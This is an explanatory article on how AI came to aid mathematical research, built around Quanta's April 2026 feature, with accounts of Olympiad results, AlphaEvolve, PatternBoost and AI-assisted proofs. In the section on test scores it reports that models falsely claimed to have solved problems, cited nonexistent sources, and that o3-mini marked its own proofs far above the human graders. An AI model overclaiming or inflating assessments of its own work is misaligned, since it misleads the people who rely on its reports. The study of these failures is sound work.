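# From error-prone tool to research aid: how mathematicians' view of AI changed, as Quanta Magazine reported it in April 2026

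## What did the Quanta article report, and whom did it quote?

*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* is a feature article by the journalist Konstantin Kakaes about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in mathematical research. Quanta Magazine, an online magazine about science and mathematics, published it on 13 April 2026. Its subtitle ends "Mathematicians think this is just the beginning."

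Kakaes reported that some mathematicians had dismissed AI models as "too error-prone to be useful". Then, in July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high school students, and some of the doubters began to experiment with them. These early users were surprised to find that the models could help with new results as well as with puzzles. Work that had taken weeks or months sometimes took a day.

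He also cautioned that "no single new result is a world-beating breakthrough", though he judged some of the results to be about as good as what professional journals publish. The AI's share of the work varied a good deal. In some cases algorithms formulated a statement, proved it and verified the proof with little human help, while in others a mathematician got a new idea for a proof from a long exchange with a chatbot. Kakaes was writing about early users and gave no figure for how many mathematicians had changed their minds.

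### How research mathematics works

Research mathematicians work on open problems, questions whose answers nobody has yet proved, whereas the people who set Olympiad problems already know the answers. When the evidence points towards one answer to an open problem, mathematicians may propose it as a conjecture, which they believe but have not proved.

The evidence often consists of worked cases, which cannot prove a general statement however many there are. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

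A proof covers all the cases at once. It starts from axioms or theorems already proved, and each step must follow logically from what came before. One bad step invalidates the proof, as a well-known trick shows. Let a and b be equal numbers other than zero.

1. Since a = b, multiplying both sides by a gives a² = ab.
2. Subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b².
3. Factoring gives (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b).
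4. Dividing both sides by a − b gives a + b = b.
5. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, and so 2 = 1.

Only step 4 is wrong, because it divides by a − b, which is zero. The other steps are valid algebra, but they don't support the conclusion. A faulty argument for a true statement doesn't support it either. Parts of the argument may be worth keeping, and someone may repair it, but until then the problem stays open.

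Some open problems call instead for a construction, an explicit example showing that an object with given properties exists. A construction can be very hard to find, but a computer can often check it, which makes constructions a natural target for computer search.

The most prominent voice in the Quanta article is Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, who holds the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) set out five stages that a proof goes through: somebody produces it, somebody verifies it, the authors explain it clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and eventually it enters the standard theory of the field. A new proof usually becomes public as a preprint, a paper released before a journal has reviewed it. The journal then asks other experts, called referees, to examine it, mostly without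 pay or public credit.

An unchecked solution has little value because an expert still has to spend time checking it. Tao argued that aiming only to solve as many problems as possible would produce many wrong solutions, which mathematicians with public email addresses already receive regularly.

Computers can also check proofs. A formal proof is written in a computer language, such as Lean, that lets a program examine every step. Tao said its correctness no longer depends on "the reputation or the diligence of its author". Writing one by hand is slow and takes mathematical skill of its own, so researchers have turned to autoformalization, the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements and proofs.

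### What a language model is

Most of the tools in the article depend on language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks, such as generating or summarising text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. The user types a request, called a prompt, and the model produces text such as an answer, code or an attempted proof.

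The underlying system is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units. Adjustable numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between the units. Developers first train the network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights when it predicts badly. This stage takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. In a second stage, developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. For mathematics and code, they can check automatically whether an answer is right and base the reward on that.

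Newer models, which Bengio and colleagues call reasoning systems, also write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. This uses more computing power per question and has improved their performance, particularly in mathematics.

Neither stage of training guarantees that what the model writes is true. When a model presents false or misleading information as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. Readers can tolerate occasional errors in many kinds of writing, but a single false step invalidates a proof, and it may read as fluently as the true steps around it.

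### What mathematicians were using AI for

After its opening, the Quanta article has five titled parts. The first covers the early history of AI in mathematics and a Google DeepMind system called AlphaEvolve. The second covers conversations with language models and a proof that came out of them. The third and fourth describe teams' work on more abstract problems, and the fifth covers errors, teaching and the future.

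Most of the examples also have a paper by the mathematicians involved. Two of these papers involve AlphaEvolve, which performs an evolutionary search. It keeps the best of many candidate programs, has a language model vary them, scores the results with a fixed piece of code called the evaluator, and repeats. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried the system on problems from several fields. Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, applied it to permutations, the possible orderings of a list.

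The papers on proofs relied on language models more directly. In *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, Jang and Ryu (2025) used ChatGPT on a question in optimization, the study of how to find a function's lowest or highest value. In *The motivic class of the space of genus 0 maps*, Bryan, Elek and colleagues (2026) used tools built on Gemini for a theorem in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes that polynomial equations define. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed questions from their own research as a test for AI systems.

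| Use | Example | Date | Who or what checks the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | Igor Pak finds references and connections with ChatGPT that Google Scholar misses | At the time of the article, April 2026 | The reader, by looking up the reference |
| Conversation | Johannes Schmitt talks ideas through with language models | During 2025 | The user, who drops the bad ideas |
| Conversation | Ernest Ryu has language models fill gaps in his lecture notes | Summer 2025 | The user |
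| Search for constructions | Georgiev and colleagues try AlphaEvolve on 67 problems | January to May 2025; paper in November 2025 | The evaluator |
| Search for constructions | Ellenberg and colleagues find large hypercubes among permutations | October 2025; preprint in January 2026 | The evaluator, then a human proof |
| Proof finding | Jang and Ryu prove that Nesterov's method converges | October 2025 | The mathematicians, step by step |
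| Proof finding | Bryan and colleagues prove a theorem about maps from a sphere | Preprint in January 2026 | The mathematicians, line by line |
| Proof finding | Abouzaid and colleagues pose ten questions with encrypted answers | February 2026 | Mathematicians who know the answers |
| Formal checking | No worked case; Tao thinks AI could formalize a significant fraction of mathematics | At the time of the article, April 2026 | A proof-checking program |

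The last row has the least support. Kakaes wrote that mathematicians hope formal proof will protect them from a flood of wrong AI-generated papers, but that formalization is still slow and something of a craft. In the cases he described at length, people did the final checking.

The table is also a list of successes. Tao warned Kakaes that the models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Only the AlphaEvolve trial and First Proof began from a fixed list of problems, so only they can give even a rough success rate. A single good proof is solid evidence that AI can help in this way, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed.

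### The people quoted

Kakaes quoted fourteen people by name, listed here in the order in which they first speak. He gave only a state or a country for Ellenberg, Libedinsky and Williamson, so their institutions come from the paper by Ellenberg and colleagues.

| Person | Institution | Speaks about |
|---|---|---|
| Terence Tao | University of California, Los Angeles | The usefulness of AI since 2025, the need to validate its output, and its lack of long-term strategy |
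| Daniel Litt | University of Toronto | The pace of change, AI-generated nonsense, and what AI may do within 20 years |
| Akshay Venkatesh | Institute for Advanced Study | What mathematicians should try to keep of their culture |
| Jeremy Avigad | Carnegie Mellon University | Why companies are interested in AI for mathematics |
| Javier Gómez-Serrano | Brown University | Working with AlphaEvolve, and the time it saves |
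| Igor Pak | University of California, Los Angeles | Literature search, and problems he thinks AI will not solve |
| Johannes Schmitt | Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Zurich | Language models as conversation partners that make many mistakes |
| Ernest Ryu | University of California, Los Angeles (on leave) | Finding a proof with ChatGPT |
| Nicolás Libedinsky | Universidad de Chile | The difficulty of the permutation problem, and his surprise at AlphaEvolve's output |
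| Geordie Williamson | University of Sydney | How easy experiments have become, and fear for the value of the craft |
| Jordan Ellenberg | University of Wisconsin–Madison | A discovery that the team had not asked for |
| Ravi Vakil | Stanford University | A proof found with Gemini tools, and who deserves credit for the idea |
| Joel David Hamkins | University of Notre Dame | Poor AI-written papers sent to journals, and the end of homework |
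| Ken Ono | University of Virginia (on leave) | The effect of AI on training and jobs |

The article names two more people but only paraphrases them. Pushmeet Kohli, Google DeepMind's vice president of science, said the company began attempting mathematical problems in 2018. François Charton, now at the start-up Axiom Math, began using machine learning on such problems in 2019. Kakaes also quoted an unnamed mathematician "at a leading research university" on the danger that AI will speed up today's researchers while preventing the training of new ones.

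Half of the fourteen (Tao, Gómez-Serrano, Ryu, Libedinsky, Williamson, Ellenberg and Vakil) wrote or co-wrote the papers behind the examples. They can describe in detail what the tools did on their own problems, but they are a poor guide to the profession as a whole because Kakaes sought out people who used AI. Ryu and Ono had by then taken leave to work for AI companies.

The article opens with doubters who changed their minds about AI, but nobody in it describes having first dismissed AI and later come round. Ryu comes closest, since he remembered being sceptical but optimistic before he tried ChatGPT on an open problem. Schmitt described researchers who gave up on language models because so much of the output was wrong, but he counted himself among those who put up with the errors.

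### Kakaes's own change of mind

Kakaes, the reporter, later gave the clearest account of such a reversal. In September 2026, in *Transformation*, a new weekly Quanta dispatch on mathematics and AI, he described how he came to write the feature. When he began reporting it in the autumn of 2025, he expected AI to have a limited impact on mathematics and to turn out like any other tool, with "certain interesting niche uses". He knew that language models hallucinate, and he had found them unreliable in his own limited use. After 25 years in journalism, he was also used to hype from the technology industry.

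What he found over the following months surprised him. He wrote that fundamental change "had not yet arrived", but that he could no longer avoid the conclusion that it was coming. His view is more guarded than the April headline, which declares that the revolution has arrived, and it better fits the useful but modest results described in the article.

Kakaes wrote this about five months after the feature came out, when the scale of the change had, in his words, "become clearer", and hindsight may have sharpened the contrast with what he first expected. In May, he had discussed the article with Samir Patel, the magazine's editor in chief, on The Quanta Podcast's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The episode's description already expressed worry as well as wonder at the new abilities, and described a conversation about why mathematicians do mathematics as well as how.

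## Why did mathematicians think AI too error-prone, and what changed in 2025?

Mathematicians who dismissed language models as too error-prone had good reason to, since a single false step invalidates a proof. Suppose that a model writes a proof of 50 steps, that each step is right with probability 0.98, and that the errors are independent of one another. The probability that the whole proof is right is then

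0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or about 36%. Longer proofs fare worse. At 200 steps, the same model would produce a sound proof less than 2% of the time.

To get the 50-step proof right nine times out of ten, the model would need to be about 99.8% accurate at each step. The difference between 98% and 99.8% is hard to notice in a single step, but over 50 steps it turns a tool that usually fails into one that usually works. These figures are only an illustration, because some steps are much harder than others and so real errors aren't independent. Still, they suggest how models could seem useless for proofs for years and then improve quickly.

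The false steps read as fluently as the true ones, so a reader has to check all 50 steps, which may take an expert longer than writing the proof unaided.

### Test scores before mid-2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues, 2023) soon tested it on 709 prompts, including textbook exercises, proofs with missing pieces, Olympiad-style problems, integrals and requests for definitions. Experts gave the answers 1,636 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3.5 as a pass. Two versions of ChatGPT from January 2023 averaged 3.20 and 3.29. GPT-4, the next model, averaged 4.15 on a selection of 170 prompts but still failed on the Olympiad problems and on a chapter of graduate-level functional analysis.

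One prompt asked for a proof that if two sets A and B are compact, then so is A + B, the set of all sums of a point in A and a point in B. In the plane, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges. ChatGPT replied that the statement was false and offered a horizontal and a vertical line segment as a counterexample, but their sum is a filled square with its edges, which is compact. The models almost never expressed uncertainty, even when completely wrong. They did best at looking up facts, and Frieder and colleagues recommended them as a kind of search engine for people who could already tell a right answer from a wrong one.

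AI models scored much lower on harder questions. In late 2024 Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, launched FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original problems that more than 70 mathematicians helped to write. Each answer is an exact number, so a computer can mark it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who later wrote problems for the benchmark, gives the first score as 2%. People expected models to stay below 5% for years, but models were scoring 10 to 25% within months.

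An early high score by OpenAI's model o3 was controversial because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to nearly all the problems and solutions (*Thinking Machines*, 2025). OpenAI and Epoch AI replied that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on them, and Epoch AI had kept back 50 problems for independent tests. Later scores suggest that leaked answers alone don't explain the progress. In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported that a system had solved 23 of 48 problems in the hardest tier, in a test that Epoch AI ran without showing the developers the problems.

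FrontierMath grades only the final answer, and a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) graded whole proofs in *Proof or Bluff?*. They tested models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release in March, so the problems could not have been in their training data. Each model tried each problem four times. Two judges with Olympiad experience marked every solution out of 7, with partial credit, so the maximum score across the six problems was 42.

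The first six models all scored below 5%. The team later tested five more. The best of the eleven, a May 2025 version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points, or 30%. Only one of the 168 solutions written by the seven weakest models earned full marks.

The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know whether they have. They called crucial steps "trivial" and assumed that a pattern in small cases would continue, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited sources that did not exist. The models also could not be trusted to mark the work. Given the marking scheme and a correct solution, OpenAI's o3-mini awarded its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while the human judges gave them 0.9.

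Petrov and colleagues traced one odd habit to training. Developers often reward a model for putting a short final answer in a marked box, where a program can check it, but the Olympiad required arguments. One problem was to find all the whole numbers with a certain property. The model QwQ correctly worked out that these were the even numbers, but then put only the number 2 in its box.

### What mathematicians expected

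Some who were enthusiastic about computers were also cautious about what they could do alone. In *What is the point of computers?*, his paper for the International Congress of Mathematicians, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard (2022) wrote that he would eat his hat if "a computer, all by itself" proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, within ten years. He said the same of any open problem of interest to mainstream pure mathematicians.

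In the paper, Buzzard mainly makes the case for proof assistants, the programs that check formal proofs. He was also optimistic about more modest help, and expected that within the same ten years computers would fill in the proofs of minor results, point out counterexamples and search databases of theorems. In a footnote he called predictions beyond ten years unwise, because computer science sometimes moves very quickly.

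Geordie Williamson, one of the mathematicians in the Quanta article, had used neural networks in research for years and still doubted language models. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the notes for his lecture at the 2026 congress, Williamson (2026) observed that most mathematicians had by then asked a language model a question and received a useful answer. He wrote that many people, "myself included", had predicted only two years earlier that this would not happen, a kind of first-hand admission that the Quanta article lacked.

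### The small earlier field

Before 2025, a few researchers were applying machine learning to mathematics, mostly to tasks where wrong outputs did little harm. *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019), by Guillaume Lample and François Charton, describes a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, that learned to find integrals and solve differential equations and outperformed standard mathematical software. Some of its answers were wrong, but separate software checked its output. Checking an integral is routine even when finding it is hard, because differentiating the answer should give back the original function.

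DeepMind took a different approach in work with Williamson and two other mathematicians, András Juhász and Marc Lackenby. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, used neural networks to find patterns in data and left the proofs to people. A mathematician who suspects that one quantity depends on some others generates many examples and trains a network to predict that quantity from the others. If the network does better than chance, there may be a real relationship. The mathematician then measures how sensitive the prediction is to each input to see which inputs matter.

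They illustrated the idea with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids:

faces = edges − vertices + 2.

A cube has 12 edges and 8 vertices, which gives 6 faces. A network trained on the number of edges, number of vertices, volume and surface area of many solids could learn to predict the number of faces, and the analysis should show that volume and surface area are irrelevant.

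The team applied this to knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. A network predicted an algebraic quantity called the signature, σ, from a knot's geometry, and three of the geometric measurements turned out to carry almost all the information. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured that

|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

for some constants c₁ and c₂. Several large datasets supported this, but it was false, and the team itself constructed counterexamples. They then proved a different inequality,

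|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume ÷ r³,

where r is another geometric measurement, the injectivity radius.

Their second project, on a 40-year-old conjecture about permutations, produced a formula that agreed with about three million computed cases. *Combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig R-polynomials of elementary intervals* (2023) later adapted the idea to prove the conjecture in a special case.

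A critical review, *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), argued that ordinary statistics could have revealed the knot relationship, though not the second result. This weakens the case that neural networks were necessary, but doesn't affect the theorem about knots. Two years after the collaboration, Williamson (2023) called the impact of deep learning on pure mathematics "modest" in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* and said he still found it hard to use in his research.

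### PatternBoost

Other systems searched for constructions. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which found ways to multiply matrices with fewer steps, and FunSearch, which paired a language model with code that evaluated its output. Charton, Jordan Ellenberg, Adam Wagner and Williamson wanted something that mathematicians could run without great expertise or industrial computing power. The result was PatternBoost, which Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues (2024), in *PatternBoost*, introduced with a problem whose answer is known. If you draw lines between 20 points, how many can you draw without forming a triangle? The maximum is 100, which you reach by splitting the points into two groups of ten and joining every point in one group to every point in the other. PatternBoost had to find this by itself:

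1. A simple search program starts with no lines and adds them at random, avoiding triangles, until no more fit. In 40,000 runs, the most common total was 66 lines. The best was 99, which came up twice.
2. The program keeps the best quarter of these drawings, writes each one as a string of symbols and trains a small transformer to produce similar strings.
3. The transformer writes 100,000 new strings. Only 37,000 had the right length to describe a drawing at all.
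4. The search program repairs each usable drawing by deleting lines until no triangles remain, and then adds whatever lines it can. This time 46 runs reached 100.
5. The best drawings become the next training set, and the cycle repeats.

The transformer got most of its strings wrong, but this didn't matter because the search program repaired small faults and a scoring rule ranked the results, so nobody had to read the failures. Charton and colleagues stressed that the method depends on being able to evaluate an example "mechanically, reliably, and quickly".

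Its main success was to disprove a conjecture about cubes in higher dimensions. In a cube of dimension d, one can travel along the edges from any corner to any other in at most d steps. How many edges can one delete and still keep this true? A known construction keeps

2ᵈ + C − 2

edges, where C is the number of ways to choose d/2 things from d, rounding d/2 down if necessary. The mathematician Niall Graham conjectured that nobody could do better. For d = 6 the formula gives 64 + 20 − 2 = 82 edges, and PatternBoost found a way to keep only 81. One such example is enough to refute the conjecture, and it was the first progress on the problem in 30 years.

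PatternBoost also improved on a search for as many points as possible in a 64-by-64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Conventional methods had found 108 points after about three months of computing, and the team reached 110 within a few days using the transformer. PatternBoost was weaker at drawing as many lines as possible between 34 points without forming a loop of four. The team reached 95 lines, well short of the known maximum of 102. On another problem, a search program the mathematicians had designed by hand narrowly beat PatternBoost.

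### The 2025 Olympiad

None of this showed that a language model could write a reliable proof. The International Mathematical Olympiad tests that skill with six problems, each worth 7 points, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025 a gold medal required 35 of the 42 points, the equivalent of five perfect solutions. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reports that only the top twelfth of contestants win gold.

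Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal-level results on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The systems were Google DeepMind's Gemini and an undisclosed OpenAI model, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026). OpenAI announced first, just after the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind waited until the following Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. In a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, OpenAI's Alexander Wei said the model had worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and had written its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five problems for 35 points, and three former medallists graded the work independently, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder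 tasks*.

TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reported an objection from Thang Luong of Google DeepMind that OpenAI had not used the Olympiad's official marking guidelines. Luong worked for a competitor, but his objection is fair when deciding who may claim a medal. It casts less doubt on AI's ability to solve the problems, because other systems solved just as many. One of them, from the start-up Harmonic, wrote its solutions in Lean, and a program checked every step. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that people translated the problem statements into Lean by hand and the system did the rest. None of these systems solved the sixth problem, widely seen as the hardest.

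A year earlier, DeepMind had reached silver-medal level by solving four problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) notes that those systems combined a language model with classic search algorithms. Wei credited the 2025 result to two more general changes. OpenAI had extended reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, without aiming it specifically at the Olympiad, and had let the model use much more computing power while answering.

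OpenAI did not release the model, so outsiders could not measure what each change contributed. Work on other models suggests that the extra computing matters a great deal. Publicly available models that answered the 2025 problems in the ordinary way had failed to earn even a bronze medal, but *Winning Gold at IMO 2025* describes how such models reached gold level when made to check and correct their own solutions. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), a fairly small model scored 21 points on the 2025 problems when it answered directly and 35 with additional computing. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the approach also worked on new problems, with repeated rounds of writing, checking and revising producing a score of 30 points at the 2026 Olympiad, enough for gold that year.

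Research differs from Olympiad problems, which have known solutions that contestants can find in a few hours and graders can compare with the attempts. Olympiad solutions are also short. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) counts between 320 and 639 words and symbols in human solutions to the six problems of 2025. A research proof may run to dozens of pages, with many more places for errors. The same paper describes a system that solved five of the six Olympiad problems and also offered solutions to conjectures in number theory. Specialists who examined the number theory solutions found that some were incorrect.

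### Everyday uses

Mathematicians therefore had reason to start with tasks whose output they could easily check, such as finding earlier work. Igor Pak told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT was "fantastic in finding the right references", including connections that Google Scholar misses because it doesn't search by meaning. Searching by meaning matters in mathematics because two fields may use different names for the same idea, and someone who knows only one name can't easily search for the other. A model may invent a reference, but the user can usually discover that by looking it up.

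Johannes Schmitt said language models also became "good conversation partners" during 2025, even though they seldom gave the full answer. Some colleagues gave up on the models, but he tolerated "the pain of talking to this bullshitting model" because he could ignore the bad ideas and keep the good ones.

He found the mistakes strange as well as frequent. Hardly anyone with mathematical training would make so many basic errors and also come up with subtle, original and correct ideas. So an elementary blunder doesn't show that the rest of a model's work is worthless, as it might with a colleague's. Both kinds of user are responding sensibly to the same output. The better approach for each person depends on how quickly they can spot the errors and how much they value a good idea.

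In the summer of 2025, while working on his lecture notes, Ernest Ryu asked language models to fill in details of proofs he had partly forgotten. Sometimes they found mistakes in his reasoning, a few of them major, or suggested a simpler proof. He was well placed to check the suggestions because he was preparing to teach the material. That autumn he solved an open problem with ChatGPT's help.

These habits took time to spread. In early May 2026, almost ten months after the Olympiad, Williamson still thought he needed several slides to convince mathematicians that language models could sometimes help with research.

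### Schmitt's own AI-assisted paper

*Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (Schmitt, 2025), published in December, presents a small theorem in algebraic geometry and records how AI contributed. The theorem concerns surfaces with g holes and n marked points. It deals with numbers called descendant integrals, each of which depends on a list of n whole numbers, one for each marked point, that add up to 3g − 3 + n. Schmitt wanted to know which lists give the largest and smallest values.

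For surfaces without holes there is a simple formula. With six marked points the list must add up to 3, and the value is 3! divided by the product of the factorials of the entries:

- (3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives 1
- (2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives 3
- (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) gives 6

Spreading the total out evenly increases the value. For surfaces with holes no such formula exists, so the general case needs another argument.

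Schmitt came across the question at a hackathon, while looking for something to try on OpenEvolve, a public counterpart of AlphaEvolve. Anthropic's Claude, which was helping him set up the experiment, pointed out the pattern in the hole-free case. The evolutionary search then quickly settled on evenly spread lists. Schmitt formulated the general conjecture, colleagues confirmed that it was open, and he submitted it to IMProofBench, a project that tests AI models on research-level proofs.

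Several models proved only the easy case or made vague suggestions, and some gave false counterexamples. At least one cited a nonexistent 2018 article in the *Journal of Differential Geometry*. But OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro repeatedly found the same correct strategy without human help.

Their proof changes two entries of the list at a time and keeps their sum fixed. As one entry grows and the other shrinks, the integrals form a sequence S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on. It reads the same in both directions, and a general theorem of geometry gives

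Sₜ² ≥ Sₜ₋₁ × Sₜ₊₁.

These facts imply that the sequence rises or stays level until the middle, then comes back down. Moving one unit from a larger entry to one at least 2 smaller therefore never reduces the value. Repeating the move leads to a list whose entries differ by at most 1, which must give the maximum. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reversed the argument to show that putting the whole total on one point gives the minimum.

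The published proof of the maximum is almost word for word what GPT-5 wrote. Schmitt corrected a wrong formula that Claude had helped to spot in the accompanying remarks. He also had Claude and GPT-5.2 translate the part about sequences and lists into Lean, which took several hours. He had never used Lean before and did not edit the code. The geometric part was not translated into Lean, and Schmitt wrote a proof of it himself.

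He marked human- and AI-written passages in different colours and warned that publicity about AI can make a result seem more important than it is. He called his theorem "a neat little result", arguably on the borderline of what deserves a paper.

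## How did an AI-guided program search do on 67 mathematical problems?

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve was not publicly available, unlike OpenEvolve, which Schmitt used. From January to May 2025, DeepMind mathematicians Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Wagner worked with Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao to try it on 67 problems. By Quanta Magazine's count, AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other 8.

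### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a question, a first attempt at a program and an evaluator. According to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, a language model then proposes hundreds or thousands of changes to the first attempt, and the evaluator runs and scores each new program. In every later round, Georgiev and colleagues write, the model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs, using any advice from the user. Random changes to the text would usually break a program, but the model makes sensible changes to the code. As with PatternBoost, bad outputs do little harm because low-scoring programs are dropped.

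PatternBoost's transformer wrote out mathematical objects directly, but searching for programs that produce them can make good ones easier to find. Suppose you want to join 50 points with as many lines as possible while avoiding loops of three or four lines. A conventional search starts from a random drawing, adds or removes one line at a time and keeps the changes that help. It often gets stuck at a messy drawing that no single change can improve. The best drawing, known as the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has a short description as code, and many different programs produce it. The messy drawings may have no short description, so a search among programs tends to avoid them.

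This approach is slow, because a conventional search can test a huge number of drawings in the time a language model takes to write one program. To compensate, the team used "search mode", in which the evolving programs are themselves search programs. Each one receives the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it. One slow call to the language model can then start a fast search through millions of candidates. Programs that explore widely tend to do well at first, but programs that make fine adjustments later replace them. The chain of programs that produced the final object can be hard to interpret, but mathematicians can still study the object.

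"Generalizer mode" asks for more. The program must build a good object of any size n, and the evaluator tests it on many values of n. In one test with a known answer, the team asked how far a stack of n identical blocks can stick out over the edge of a table, but disguised the question as a bare scoring function. Within a couple of rounds AlphaEvolve produced the right formula, which for blocks of length 1 is

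½ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

A general program can suggest a theorem about infinitely many cases, and people can sometimes spot a pattern in it, as Ellenberg's team did when they found hypercubes among permutations. Oddly, AlphaEvolve produced programs that generalized better when the team gave it earlier solutions only for small n.

DeepMind's 2023 system FunSearch ran the same kind of cycle on a smaller scale. It evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, but it used millions of language model outputs. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, can spend hours on an evaluation and needs only thousands of outputs. It also benefits from larger language models, which FunSearch did not, so it should improve as the models do.

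### What the tally counts

According to the figures in the Quanta article, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution for 23 of the 67 problems (34%), equalled it for 54% and fell short of it for 12%. Georgiev and colleagues write less precisely that it found the best known solution again "in most of the cases" and a better one "in several". The two accounts are compatible, though "several" usually means fewer than 23.

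A precise count is difficult because many of the 67 entries contain more than one question. One entry, for example, is about finding the smallest box that holds n cubes of side 1. AlphaEvolve equalled the records for 9, 10 and 12 cubes and beat the one for 11, reducing the side of the box from about 2.912 to 2.895. Some entries were tests whose answers mathematicians had already proved to be the best possible, so AlphaEvolve could only equal them. Its success rate on the problems where improvement was possible was therefore higher than 34%.

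Other entries were attempts to disprove a conjecture, such as Sendov's. Under Sendov's conjecture, if all the zeros of a polynomial lie within distance 1 of the origin, then each zero has a critical point (a zero of the derivative) within distance 1 of it. AlphaEvolve found only the known examples in which the distance is exactly 1, which left the conjecture open. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, list Sendov's conjecture among the questions that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been resolved.

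In an earlier tally, from May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had matched the best known solution in about 75% of more than 50 problems and improved on it in 20%. The later list of 67 problems was longer, and the team had gone back to some of the problems, so the rise from 20% to 34% doesn't necessarily mean that the system had improved.

Most of the improvements were small. In one problem, for example, you choose a probability distribution for random numbers between −1/4 and 1/4, draw two numbers independently and add them. The goal is to make the peak of the sum's probability density as low as possible. If all the numbers are equally likely, the peak is 2. A better distribution lowers it to π/2, or about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured to be the minimum. The record before AlphaEvolve was 1.50992. After the team told AlphaEvolve about a known optimization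 technique, it reached 1.5032. Mathematicians had proved that the peak can't go below 1.28, so AlphaEvolve closed about 3% of the gap between the record and that limit.

As this example suggests, a construction usually settles only half of a problem. It shows that a value is possible, but a proof is still needed to show that no better value is possible. The sixth problem of the 2025 Olympiad, which the gold-winning language models failed to solve, asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover a 2025-by-2025 grid except for exactly one square in each row and column. AlphaEvolve found an optimal arrangement, according to *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026), but a contestant would also have had to prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles.

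AlphaEvolve was sometimes useful without setting a record. On a question about the zeros and critical points of polynomials, the team thought they knew the full range of possible values and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it. Its examples suggested a different range. The mathematicians had overlooked the consequences of one of their conditions, that the zeros add up to zero. They corrected the analysis and conjectured two new inequalities, which another mathematician proved after the paper came out.

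### A Kakeya set in three dimensions

The finite-field Kakeya problem uses a number system that wraps around. With the prime p = 5, the only numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and after each calculation you keep the remainder after dividing by 5, so 3 + 4 = 2. A point in three dimensions is a list of three such numbers, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 points. A line is the set of points you reach by starting at one point and adding the same step until you return to the start. Every line has 5 points, and there are 31 directions.

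A Kakeya set contains at least one complete line in every direction. The whole space is one example, and the problem is to find the smallest. Thirty-one lines with no points in common would need 155 points, more than the space has, so the lines have to share points, but it is less obvious how much they can share.

For primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17, AlphaEvolve found a construction with

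p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

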